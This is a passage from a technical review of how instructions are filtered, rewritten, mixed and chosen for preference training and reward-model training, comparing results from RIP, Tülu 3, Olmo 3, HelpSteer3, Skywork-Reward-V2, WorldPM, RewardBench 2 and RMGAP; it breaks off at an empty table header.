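RIP, the filter that CoT-Self-Instruct adapted, originally used three measurements. It takes the best and worst of the 64 responses as the preference pair, then measures the worst response's reward, the worst response's length and the gap between the two rewards. Yu and colleagues included the length and the gap because they expect unclear instructions to also lead to short answers and widely varying interpretations. They tried cut-offs at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each measurement. If the three measurements were independent, removing the worst quarter on each would leave 42% of the instructions, and removing the worst half on each would leave 12.5%.

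Training on the filtered set raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 57.8%, from 20.9% before preference training. Training on unfiltered WildChat instructions already gave about 48.4%, so filtering accounts for 9.4 points of the gain. Filtering also added 8.7 points on Arena-Hard and 9.9 on WildBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, Yu and colleagues emphasise a rise on Arena-Hard from 67.5 to 82.9, but 67.5 is the original model's score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

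They also used the surviving instructions as seeds to generate new ones, then filtered those too. This raised the 8B model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 60.2%, but it scored lower on Arena-Hard and WildBench than with the filtered WildChat instructions.

#### Rewriting instructions

Lee and colleagues have the model write two responses to each of 32,000 instructions. If the lower-scoring one falls below the threshold, GPT-4o rates the instruction on the seven criteria and uses that feedback to rewrite it. The model responds to the new version, and the process can repeat up to three times. The two GPT-4o calls cost about $0.0026 per instruction.

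The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates for Llama 3 8B.

| Training data | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.15 |
| Original | 11.90 |
| Instructions paraphrased | 9.75 |
| Responses revised | 11.81 |
| Original, filtered by reward | 9.00 |
| Rewritten, filtered by reward | 10.09 |
| Filtered with RIP | 8.63 |
| Rewritten | 18.78 |

Rewriting clearly did best here, while paraphrasing and every kind of filtering did worse than leaving the data unchanged. Rewriting often adds missing information, which paraphrasing doesn't. In a separate test where GPT-4o rewrote every instruction once, the win rate was 16.23% without comments on the seven criteria and 19.54% with them, so more than half of the gain over the original data didn't depend on the comments.

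ArmoRM both selected the instructions to rewrite and labelled the preference pairs, so the rewriting could have favoured instructions whose responses match ArmoRM's biases. Lee and colleagues tested this by using a second reward model for the labels, and in another experiment they replaced ArmoRM completely. The next table gives their results, again as length-corrected win rates. SimPO is an alternative to DPO that doesn't need a reference model.

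| Setup | Original (%) | Rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO, main experiment | 11.90 | 18.78 |
| Llama, SimPO | 15.90 | 20.30 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 12.95 | 14.60 |
| Mistral 7B, SimPO | 16.83 | 17.40 |
| Llama, DPO, second reward model labels the pairs | 11.71 | 13.86 |
| Llama, DPO, different reward model throughout | 16.56 | 17.20 |
| Llama, DPO, fine-tuned Llama rewrites instead of GPT-4o | 17.59 | 19.00 |

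Rewriting helped in all seven comparisons, but the headline gain of 6.9 points is the largest. In the last two rows, the original data gave about 5 points more than in the main experiment, and rewriting added only 0.6 and 1.4 points. It is probably safer to expect a gain of one or two points than seven.

Results were also mixed in online training, where the model repeatedly generated new preference data. Lee and colleagues rewrote every instruction once per round. After three rounds, the length-corrected win rate was only 0.3 to 0.7 points higher than without rewriting, depending on how they labelled the pairs. Two of the three methods had lower average scores on MT-Bench. In one failure they examined, the model was asked to return a list of names in a particular data format but added extra text and invalid entries.

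### Why RIP's gains didn't recur

RIP produced large gains in its own paper but lowered the win rate from 11.90% to 8.63% in Lee and colleagues' comparison, most likely because filtering removed too much data. Filtering their rewritten set by reward also cut the win rate, from 18.78% to 10.09%, even though it presumably kept the instructions with the best responses. The RIP paper started with 190,000 instructions and could lose most of them and still have enough to train on, while Lee and colleagues started with 32,000.

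Their threshold may have been very strict too. They say that 0.13 marks the top 30% of response scores, but also that it led them to rewrite about 30% of instructions. These can't both be true, because if 70% of responses score below 0.13, at least 70% of instructions have a response that does. If the reward filter used the same threshold on the original set, it would have left at most 9,600 instructions.

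The number of responses also matters. Suppose a confusing instruction leads to a terrible response 10% of the time. The chance of seeing at least one is 99.9% with 64 responses but only 19% with two. If Lee and colleagues had applied RIP to their usual pairs of responses, it would have missed many weak instructions and rejected some good ones because of one unlucky response.

The sources also differ. WildChat is a raw log with some nonsensical text, whereas UltraFeedback draws on existing datasets, so filtering it may help less. Yu and colleagues also searched for good thresholds, and a threshold that suits one source and model may not suit another. A fairer comparison would use 64 responses per instruction on both sources and include a random subset of the same size as each filtered set, to show how much of the drop comes from having fewer instructions.

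### What filtering can remove

Filters can make an instruction set narrower while raising average benchmark scores. If kind $k$ has share $p_k$ and the filter keeps a proportion $a_k$ of it, its new share is

$$p_k'=\frac{p_k a_k}{\sum_j p_j a_j}$$

Suppose 3,800 of 190,000 instructions (2%) contain a false premise. A filter keeps 25% of all instructions but only 5% of those with a false premise, because the responses to them are often poor. The filtered set has 47,500 instructions, of which 190 (0.4%) contain a false premise. Training then includes few requests of the kind that InstructGPT handled poorly, and a benchmark without false premises wouldn't reveal the problem.

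RIP's length rule can remove ordinary requests. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* applies RIP with a minimum length of 1,878 for the rejected response. A 60-word email is too short whether the unit is characters or tokens, so the rule would almost always remove a request for an email declining a meeting. The paper also excludes all non-English instructions. Yu and colleagues report that RIP removes unsafe and ambiguous instructions and eliminates some clusters entirely. This may improve general helpfulness, but a model also needs practice in refusing unsafe requests and clarifying ambiguous ones.

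Rewriting keeps the number of instructions the same but can replace the difficult part of a request. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a question about how to chop vegetables with a corkscrew became a request for safe chopping with a knife. Another request was for a sentence using five synonyms of an unspecified word, and GPT-4o specified "happy". Both rewrites remove a chance for the model to learn to point out a problem with a request. People who compared 60 instructions with their rewrites judged that 8.3% had changed substantially and 21.7% slightly.

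Reward scores are an imperfect guide to which instructions should be filtered out or rewritten. In a small test of 30 instructions, half of them selected for rewriting, decisions based on the scores matched the majority view of three people 76.7% of the time. Developers can reduce the damage from wrong decisions by filtering each kind of request separately, comparing each kind's share of the set before and after filtering, and reading a sample of what they discard.

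A poor response to a difficult instruction may reflect the model's limits instead of bad wording. *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following* (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) generated 48,000 instructions that combine 23 kinds of constraint that a program can check, and found that training on moderately difficult instructions led to better generalisation across tasks. This supports limiting the share of extremely hard instructions, but not removing every instruction that gets a bad response.

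Kim and colleagues also found that preference pairs with a large difference in quality generally worked better than pairs with a small one, and that combining the two often worked best. This seems to contradict RIP, which discards instructions with a large reward gap, but the kind of request may explain the difference. When a program checks the response, a large gap means the model can follow the constraints but doesn't always do so, which makes the instruction useful for training. But a large gap on an open-ended request may mean the model had to guess what the user wanted. Developers therefore have more reason to keep instructions with large gaps when they can verify the answers. They can also set aside the hardest instructions for later, since these may become moderately difficult as the model improves.

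## Comparing and mixing user-collected and model-generated instructions

After cleaning a log of user instructions and a set of generated ones, a developer has to decide how much of each to use.

User-collected instructions are realistic, but many logged conversations may be unusable. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) started with the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Dropping toxic conversations left 732,392, and removing duplicate opening instructions left 453,889.

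Generated instructions have their own problems. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes removing those that mention a date cutoff, because they seemed to make the model invent cutoffs for itself.

Generation is most useful for tasks that logs rarely contain. For the open model family described in *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) had models write entire conversations with simulated tools, involving 42,600 functions. The conversations with real tools used only 11 functions but more often needed several steps. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) warns that generated instructions are often too easy or too hard. Developers can adjust that difficulty, though, while a log limits them to what people asked.

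For languages with few user instructions, developers can translate instructions from another language, though these keep their original topics, such as American taxes. Ma and colleagues translated their instructions into Japanese and had models answer them. Models trained on the resulting data followed Japanese instructions better but still lacked knowledge of Japanese culture.

Most of the cost comes from generating responses, whether users or a model wrote the instructions. *WILDCHAT-50M* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) used about 10,000 hours of H100 GPU time to have more than 50 open models answer over a million WildChat conversations each. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $400 per model.

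Licensing and privacy are harder to manage with user data. Lambert and colleagues excluded ShareGPT from Tülu 3 because its users hadn't agreed to model training, and they also had to remove the ShareGPT portion of UltraFeedback. Feuer and Hegde left WildChat's user messages unchanged and acknowledge that personal information may remain. Generated instructions reduce the privacy risk, but private details can still carry over from seeds taken from a log. The generator's licence may also restrict how the instructions can be used.

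### Separating instructions from responses

Comparing two datasets doesn't show which has the better instructions, because the responses usually differ too. For example, *A Survey of Large Language Models* compares ShareGPT with Self-Instruct, but ChatGPT wrote the responses in ShareGPT and an untuned GPT-3 wrote those in Self-Instruct.

Feuer and Hegde's dataset lets researchers measure the effect of the responses alone. In each run, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 250,000 WildChat conversations, changing only the model that wrote the responses. The AlpacaEval 2 scores below are length-corrected win rates, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

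| Response writer | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.0 | 6.86 | 37 | 30 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 25.1 | 6.05 | 26 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 | 6.23 | 34 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.1 | 6.26 | 38 | 33 |
| Qwen2 7B | 17.3 | 6.03 | 29 | 30 |
| Command R+ 104B | 13.4 | 6.05 | 28 | 32 |

With the same user conversations, the AlpacaEval win rate varied by almost 28 points, while the MMLU-Pro score hardly changed. Style probably explains much of the difference. In another test, a model trained on Qwen2.5's responses used bold text 2.4 times as often as one trained on Llama 3.3's. Both used bold text about as often as the models they had learned from.

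Feuer and Hegde also found that blending responses from several models worked no better than the average result of using each model's responses alone, so adding more models doesn't seem to make up for a narrow instruction set. One limitation is that users wrote their follow-up messages in reply to the original GPT responses, so some won't make sense after a different response.

Measuring the effect of the instructions requires keeping the response writer the same. Ma and colleagues did so in two comparisons of user instructions with those from Magpie, a method in which a trained model writes the user's turn. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and scored it on MT-Bench.

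| Response writer | Examples in each set | Magpie instructions | User instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

The user instructions did better both times. But with LMSYS-Chat-1M's original responses, the user-collected set scored only 4.15, even when Ma and colleagues kept the best response to each instruction. Comparing that score with Magpie's 5.82 would make the generated instructions look much better.

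### Reconsidering Magpie's advantage

Xu and colleagues report that models trained on Magpie beat models trained on earlier public datasets, including user-collected ones, both with supervised fine-tuning alone and with DPO afterward. But in WildChat, one of the user-collected datasets, GPT-3.5 wrote the responses in about 76% of conversations and GPT-4 wrote the rest. Magpie's responses came from newer Llama 3 models, so its advantage isn't good evidence that its instructions are better.

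The AlpacaEval scores also don't reflect weaknesses in math and precise instruction following. In Lambert and colleagues' tests, a Magpie-trained 8B model beat Tülu 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2 (49.0 to 34.5) but scored far lower on MATH (5.1 to 43.7) and IFEval (38.8 to 82.4). The models had different training recipes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions either.

Ma and colleagues' result has weaknesses too. They chose the user examples with the highest-rated responses from a pool of over 450,000, which may have given them more to choose from than Magpie's makers had. Zheng and colleagues warned that LMSYS-Chat-1M may contain MT-Bench questions, and any that remained would have helped the user-collected set. When OLMo 2 13B was the model being trained, Magpie did better overall, by 6.85 to 6.49, though that Magpie set had multi-turn conversations and the user set didn't.

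A better way of generating instructions can also reverse the ranking. In Yu and colleagues' DPO experiments, instructions that a model planned before writing beat filtered WildChat instructions by 4 points. So there is no good reason to think either source is better in general.

### What Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 contain

Lambert and colleagues built Tülu 3's supervised set by first training a specialised model for each skill to see what score was achievable. They then combined the training mixtures for these models and adjusted the result wherever a skill lagged. Olmo 3 is a later project from the same institute, and *WildTrace* (2026) still uses Olmo 3's instruction sets for experiments. The table shows each kind of instruction's share of each set, calculated from the published counts. The Olmo 3 figures are for Instruct, the version that answers without a long chain of reasoning.

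| Kind of instruction | Tülu 3, supervised (%) | Olmo 3, supervised (%) | Olmo 3, DPO (%) | Olmo 3, reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 12 | 14 | 12 | 29 |
| Precise constraints | 3 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Maths | 36 | 13 | 10 | 37 |
| Code | 15 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Safety and refusals | 12 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Science | 1 | 5 | 13 | 0 |
| Multilingual | 11 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Tool use | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
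| Logic and other checkable reasoning | 0 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 10 | 4 | 19 | 0 |
| **Total instructions** | **939,344** | **2,152,112** | **259,922** | **171,950** |

WildChat supplies 100,000 of Tülu 3's supervised instructions (11%) and 302,406 of Olmo 3's (14%). Another 30% of Tülu 3's set consists of maths, code and constraint-following instructions that Lambert and colleagues generated from personas.

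These counts can include repeats. The supervised set for Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, lists 752,997 maths items from one source, but each question appears up to 16 times with different responses, so there could be as few as about 47,000 different questions.

#### Removing one source at a time

Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8B supervised model without some of the sources.

| Training set | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K | Safety |
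|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 60.1 | 12.4 | 72.8 | 76.2 | 93.1 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 7.5 | 70.1 | 75.8 | 95.2 |
| Without persona data | 58.6 | 13.5 | 53.6 | 76.8 | 93.9 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 12.4 | 71.0 | 76.9 | 74.7 |
| Without maths data | 58.2 | 12.0 | 70.6 | 64.1 | 93.5 |

Removing WildChat hurt chat most, and removing the persona data hurt constraint following. The drops in the average are larger than the 0.3-point variation between training runs with different random seeds. Lambert and colleagues say GSM8K also fell without the persona data, but their figures show a slight rise. The IFEval result probably overstates the value of the persona instructions in general, because those instructions use the 25 constraint types defined in IFEval. Each test removed the responses along with the instructions.

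Ettinger and colleagues did the reverse, supplementing a base set of 100,000 examples with up to 100,000 added examples of one kind. Adding WildChat raised AlpacaEval from 5.8 to 19.2, while no other addition raised it above 6.8, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the gain. But some additions lowered other scores. Precise-constraint instructions raised IFEval from 61.7 to 74.1 but lowered a coding score from 23.2 to 14.6. Maths instructions raised the MATH score from 6.6 to 14.2 but lowered IFEval to 54.0.

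#### Unique, repeated and previously used instructions

Lambert and colleagues found that DPO performance improved as they added preference pairs with new instructions. To test the effect of repeating instructions, they used UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 instructions with four responses each. They paired those responses in more ways, which expanded the set to 383,000 pairs without adding instructions. On average, the larger set performed about as well as a set with one pair per instruction, but it did slightly worse on GSM8K and AlpacaEval.

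They also compared 100,000 instructions from the supervised stage with 100,000 unused ones from the same datasets. The unused ones did slightly better, but the best mixtures combined both. WildChat was an exception. Reusing its supervised instructions gave an average score of 62.27, while adding unused ones gave 61.55. This difference may be noise, since the published results appear to list the first combination twice, with a score of 61.25 the second time. The final 8B mixture leaves out 82,783 unused WildChat instructions that the 70B mixture includes.

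Instructions that help in supervised fine-tuning don't necessarily help in DPO. Of the three persona sets, only the constraint-following one improved its target skill in DPO. Ettinger and colleagues were similarly surprised when adding more code instructions lowered coding scores. They also found that more DPO data didn't always help, so they tuned the size of the set.

They used both experiments and judgement to choose their DPO mixture. They started with a nearly uniform random sample, tested the effect of removing or adding each kind, and designed nine mixtures by hand. The best of these beat the random sample, though choosing the best of nine probably exaggerates its advantage. They had also decided early on to limit WildChat to 35% of the mixture, which they attributed to having read its prompts for a month.

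### A mixture for a general assistant

Suppose a developer has 60,000 user instructions after cleaning and wants to train a general assistant. The developer first sets aside about 10% of users for testing, which leaves about 54,000 instructions for training. The developer also has to avoid using the test users' instructions as seeds for generating new ones. Splitting by user, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, is a precaution based more on reasoning than on experiments.

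Next, the developer sorts the remaining instructions into kinds, giving each one label, and sets a minimum of 3,000 for every kind.

| Kind | From users | Removed | Generated | Final number | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 21,600 | 0 | 0 | 21,600 | 35.5% |
| Questions and advice | 16,200 | 0 | 0 | 16,200 | 26.6% |
| Code | 8,100 | 0 | 0 | 8,100 | 13.3% |
| Role-play | 5,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 3,000 | 4.9% |
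| Maths | 1,620 | 0 | 1,380 | 3,000 | 4.9% |
| Precise constraints | 540 | 0 | 2,460 | 3,000 | 4.9% |
| False premises or missing information | 324 | 0 | 2,676 | 3,000 | 4.9% |
| Summaries of supplied documents | 216 | 0 | 2,784 | 3,000 | 4.9% |
| **Total** | **54,000** | **2,400** | **9,300** | **60,900** | **100%** |

WildChat improved chat performance in both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, which is reasonable evidence for starting with user instructions. The list of kinds of instruction is a judgement. If it left out false premises, little in the log would show that they were missing. The minimum of 3,000 is also a judgement, and 1,000 or 10,000 might work better.

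Ettinger and colleagues reduced role-play in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, but the effect of doing this has not been tested in published work. In a general chat set of about 58,000 examples, one character appeared 1,284 times and three others about 1,000 times each. The team limited each character to ten examples. A similar limit makes more sense here than deleting role-play at random, because it removes the most repetitive requests first.

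The evidence for adding generated instructions to categories that have few examples is good for supervised fine-tuning but mixed for DPO. The developer should therefore add one kind of instruction at a time and check the model's other skills. Requests for summaries need a text to summarise, so it makes sense to generate them from documents. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) describes one way to do this, in which a model links each instruction to a web document, a user and a motivation.

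The held-back test set has few examples in the same categories as the log. It would contain only about 24 requests for summaries, and if the model handled half of them well, the standard error of its success rate would be about 10 percentage points. Holding back 100 of the log's 240 summary requests would halve that error. The developer would lose 76 training instructions but could replace them with generated ones. Testing on generated requests instead would mainly measure whether the model can handle the generator's style.

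To test whether the mixture helps, the developer can train one model on 50,000 instructions sampled from it and another on 50,000 user instructions, using the same models to write the responses and the same judge to label the pairs. Both models then answer the held-back requests, and the developer compares their answers separately for each kind of request. If the generated summary requests are useful, the first model should do better than the second on real users' summary requests and no worse at writing emails.

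## Choosing instructions for reward model training

A developer with a fixed labelling budget can pay for judgments on more instructions or on more responses to each instruction. Hou and colleagues compared these options using maths questions, where each label marks a solution as correct or incorrect.

### More questions or more solutions

They started with 11,000 questions. In one series of runs, they trained reward models on all the questions, with 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions per question. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions from an eighth of the set to all of it. If they doubled the number of questions each time, the two series have the same total number of solutions at every step.

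| Labels | All questions | 40 solutions per question |
|---|---|---|
| 55,000 | 11,000 × 5 | 1,375 × 40 |
| 110,000 | 11,000 × 10 | 2,750 × 40 |
| 220,000 | 11,000 × 20 | 5,500 × 40 |
| 440,000 | 11,000 × 40 | 11,000 × 40 |

For the test, GLM4-9B-chat wrote several answers to each problem in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and a reward model chose one. At equal size, reward models trained on more questions chose better, and their advantage was larger with 64 answers to choose from than with 4. Hou and colleagues show the scores only in a chart, so the exact advantage isn't clear.

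Both designs in the second row of the table use 110,000 labels. The wider one adds 8,250 questions but has 30 fewer solutions to each of the other 2,750. The 30 extra solutions probably add little because a model's later attempts at a question often repeat mistakes from its earlier ones.

When people do the labelling, the same number of labels can take different amounts of time. Suppose a labeller needs two minutes to understand an instruction and three minutes to compare each pair of responses. In 1,000 hours, labellers could compare one pair for each of 12,000 instructions, or four pairs for each of about 4,300. The second option gives 43% more labels but covers 64% fewer instructions. The maths experiment compares sets with equal numbers of labels, so it doesn't show which option makes better use of labellers' time.

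A developer can also pay several people to judge the same pair. If each person is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority vote of three people is right about 90% of the time. But the same budget then covers only about a third as many pairs.

### From maths to open-ended requests

The maths result is good evidence that extra solutions are a poor substitute for extra questions. It is weaker evidence that variety helps, since all the questions were mathematical and the experiment changed only their number. The training and test questions also come from the same earlier research project, so the experiment didn't test the reward models on an unfamiliar kind of request.

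Preference labels are also noisier for open-ended tasks, because two people may disagree about which email is more tactful. Hou and colleagues found in their policy experiments that a larger reward model helped with reasoning but not with general chat, and they suspect the larger model overfitted noise in the preference data.

Another of their experiments suggests that improvements on one kind of instruction may not carry over to others. They trained reward models with a label for every step of a maths solution, but only one label per response for other tasks. This consistently improved the reward models' choices on MATH-500. It helped on one of the science and coding tests and hurt on the other, and the reward model's size determined which.

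Still, Lambert and colleagues found in a test with UltraFeedback that extra pairs from the same instructions didn't improve DPO on average, which is consistent with the maths result. A sensible starting point is therefore one pair per instruction, with some of the budget reserved for types of request where labels prove unreliable or the reward model does badly.

### Four broad preference datasets

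The datasets below cover many more kinds of request than the maths experiment. *UltraFeedback* (2023) is an early example. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used paid specialists, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combined and relabelled public datasets, and *WorldPM* (2025) used public forums.

| Dataset | Source of instructions | Size | Source of preferences |
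|---|---|---|---|
| *UltraFeedback* | Existing instruction sets | About 64,000 instructions with four responses each | GPT-4 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | WildChat and ShareGPT | 40,476 pairs | Three to five people per pair |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Over 40 public sources | 40 million pairs, 26 million after curation | Original labels, people and language models |
| *WorldPM* | Public forums | About 15 million examples | Forum communities |

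#### UltraFeedback

A 13B reward model trained only on UltraFeedback averaged 66.8% accuracy on human preference tests, over 6.3 points better than earlier open reward models. Adding other open preference datasets improved accuracy by another 3.1 or 4.2 points, depending on which of UltraFeedback's ratings the researchers used.

These datasets added new responses and judges as well as new instructions, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of instruction diversity. Wang and colleagues also note a weakness in the labels: GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to respond similarly.

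#### HelpSteer3

Wang and colleagues argue that later preference datasets improved more in quality than in diversity. They selected general and STEM instructions from WildChat by topic and complexity, and code and multilingual instructions from ShareGPT by language. The set covers 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages other than English. Seventeen models wrote the responses, and over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions judged them.

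They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as a reward model on different parts of the set. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects errors despite differences in style, and JudgeBench tests whether it distinguishes correct responses from incorrect ones. The scores are percentages.

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| General | 77.1 | 69.7 |
| STEM | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| Code | 73.5 | 72.0 |
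| Multilingual | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| General, STEM and code | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| All four | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer2, the previous version | 77.3 | 68.6 |

The full set has the most kinds of instruction, but it did worse on both tests than the three English parts together, probably because the parts differ in how people judged the responses. One company supplied the labelers for the three English parts, and another did so for the multilingual part.

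Mixing these parts combined two standards of judgment as well as two sets of instructions, because the reward models trained on them reacted differently to length. When the correct and incorrect responses were both short, the English and multilingual reward models were each right about 85% of the time. When the incorrect response was longer, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model's to 78.3%.

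Training on code instructions didn't make a reward model better at judging code than training on STEM instructions did. The code-trained model scored 65.5 on RM-Bench's coding questions and 54.8 on JudgeBench's, compared with 68.5 and 66.7 for the STEM-trained model. The JudgeBench scores are consistent with a test of only 42 questions, in which case the gap is five answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that their labelers rewarded comments and good coding style, while scores on both tests depend only on whether the code works. If so, more code instructions labeled the same way wouldn't fix the problem.

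The best choice of instructions also depends on the type of reward model. Wang and colleagues also trained models that write a critique before scoring. For these models, the full set gave the best JudgeBench score of the three mixtures tested, 75.1, and nearly matched the English parts on RM-Bench. Writing a critique may help a model apply different standards to different requests, but it takes over 100 times as much computation per score.

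#### Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues' method helps decide which examples to label. They begin with a small set of human-checked pairs and train a reward model on pairs labelled by language models. They then test the reward model on the human-checked pairs. For each pair it gets wrong, a program retrieves up to eight similar examples from the unchecked pool, and language models label those for the next round of training.

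The program compares embeddings of the conversation and a description of the task, leaving out the two responses. If $p$ is the reward model's probability for the response that people preferred, the number of examples it retrieves is

$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5\end{cases}$$

The brackets mean rounding up. If the reward model gives the better summary of a lease a probability of 0.3, it has made a mistake, so the program retrieves eight similar requests. If the model gives the better meeting email a probability of 0.95, the program retrieves only one. A developer with a budget for human labels could use the same rule to choose which instructions people see next. But the rule can only find weaknesses that show up in the human-checked pairs, so those pairs need to include every intended kind of request.

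The final 8B reward model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70B parameters. In tests on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the starting model. With curated pairs, performance kept rising as the set grew. A wider range of instructions therefore doesn't seem to help much if the labels are unreliable.

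Curation changed both the choice of pairs and their labels, so these results don't measure the effect of instruction diversity. In a separate test, human checking raised the average score by 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they had a detailed procedure and tools such as search engines.

Discarding a pair can also waste a good instruction. Liu and colleagues took pairs they had discarded, swapped the preferred and rejected responses, and added them to the 26 million pairs. The average rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that the main problem with many of the discarded pairs was a wrong label.

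#### WorldPM

*WorldPM* varies the amount of data and the size of the reward model, from 1.5B to 72B parameters. Larger models and more data consistently improved the detection of deceptive features in responses. Only larger models improved on questions with well-defined answers. Performance on subjective preferences did not consistently improve with model size or data.

This is another reason to be cautious about applying the maths result to requests like the meeting email. But the subjective tests measure agreement with a limited number of people or AI judges, so more forum data may teach a model what other people like without making it better at predicting those judges' preferences.

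Reward models benefited from training on forum preferences before the researchers fine-tuned them on human preference datasets of 7,000 to 800,000 examples. The gain was over 5% on many important subtasks. Because the forum data supplies instructions, responses and preferences together, we can't tell how much the variety of instructions contributed.

### Testing on new user requests

Narrow training is easy to miss if the test resembles the training data. RewardBench, the first widely used test of reward models, took many of its preference pairs from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when used to train a policy.

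Wang and colleagues point out that in RewardBench's maths questions, the correct response puts its answer in a box, while the incorrect one puts it after a heading. A reward model can therefore pick the correct response by recognising a maths question and preferring the boxed answer, without checking the maths.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 instructions, about 70% of which are previously unpublished requests from WildChat users. The researchers checked that the instructions didn't overlap with 20 common benchmarks. The instructions fall into six categories: factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers.

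In all but the last category, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Choosing from four responses is harder than choosing from two, and RewardBench 2 also has harder content, so the drop doesn't measure how much the models struggled with unfamiliar requests. If a model is right in 90% of pairs and its errors are independent, it picks the best of four 73% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster on the same questions, so the effect of adding responses is usually smaller.

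The test predicts Best-of-N performance well. Across 113 reward models, average scores on the test had a correlation of 0.87 with results on other benchmarks where the models chose from 16 responses.

#### Combining training sets

Malik and colleagues also trained reward models on two preference datasets, an earlier Skywork set and Tülu 3's. The Skywork data helped more with safety and staying on topic, while the Tülu data helped more with factual accuracy. Combining them gave a higher average score than either dataset alone for every base model tested. This supports using several sources, but the combined set was presumably larger and had more varied responses and labels.

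A broad benchmark can't replace testing the reward model on the instructions the policy will train on. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B on instructions from Tülu's preference data. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. But policy performance dropped significantly when the reward model had trained only on Skywork data, or when it came from a different family of post-trained models than the policy. The difference in model family had the larger effect.

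The Skywork data differs from Tülu's in more than its instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction coverage. Still, it makes sense to collect preference pairs for a sample of the planned policy instructions, add some to the reward model's training set and test the model on the rest.

### Matching responses to different users

A reward model that recognises high-quality responses may still not account for what a particular user wants. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 groups of responses to requests for chat, writing, reasoning and safety-related information.

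One method starts with an existing instruction and has language models write four responses in different styles. The styles vary in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure, with five levels of each. A model then writes a new instruction for each response, describing a situation where that response is the best of the four. Other models check that each instruction fits its response.

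For example, the responses in one group explain armed robbery. A short, formal definition is paired with a request from someone preparing legal documents, and a long, casual explanation with one from someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. Swapping the two would give both users the wrong kind of answer, even though each response is good.

Zhou and Li also paraphrase every tailored instruction twice to see whether the reward model ranks the responses the same way. Each group therefore has four responses and 12 instructions, for a total of 13,164 instructions. The next table shows three measures as percentages. Consistency is how often all three wordings lead to the same complete ranking.

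| Model | Correct in pairs | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank all four | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B version | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Tülu 3 8B, reward implied by DPO | 55.38 | 31.07 | 58.76 |

A general language model had the highest Best-of-N accuracy of the 24 models, at only 49.27%, and its rankings often changed with the wording. The best dedicated reward model was almost as accurate and much more consistent.

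A reward model that ignores the instruction and always ranks the four responses in the same order would choose the right response for exactly one of the four tailored instructions, so its Best-of-N accuracy would be 25%. It would be right in half the pairs and have perfect consistency. The Tülu DPO model is only slightly more accurate than that, so its fairly high consistency isn't reassuring. The Skywork model clearly uses the instructions, but not reliably enough.

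A low score on RMGAP doesn't prove that a reward model's training instructions were too narrow, because the training data may have included varied requests but always rewarded long, formal answers. RMGAP is entirely in English, focuses on style, and uses model-generated responses and tailored instructions. Zhou and Li didn't test whether a higher score leads to a better policy.

### Detecting a reward model that relies on familiar types

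The reward model may learn a harmful shortcut for each familiar type of instruction, such as "prefer the boxed answer" for maths or "prefer the longer draft" for emails. A shortcut like this can change which response scores higher, but recognising the instruction doesn't do so by itself.

Swapping the instruction while keeping the same responses can reveal this. Suppose draft A declines the budget meeting in two formal sentences, and draft B declines it in a long, friendly message that explains the clash. Instruction 1 asks for a brief note to the finance director. Instruction 2 asks for a warm, detailed email to an old colleague. The table gives hypothetical scores from two reward models.

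| Reward model | Instruction | Draft A | Draft B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
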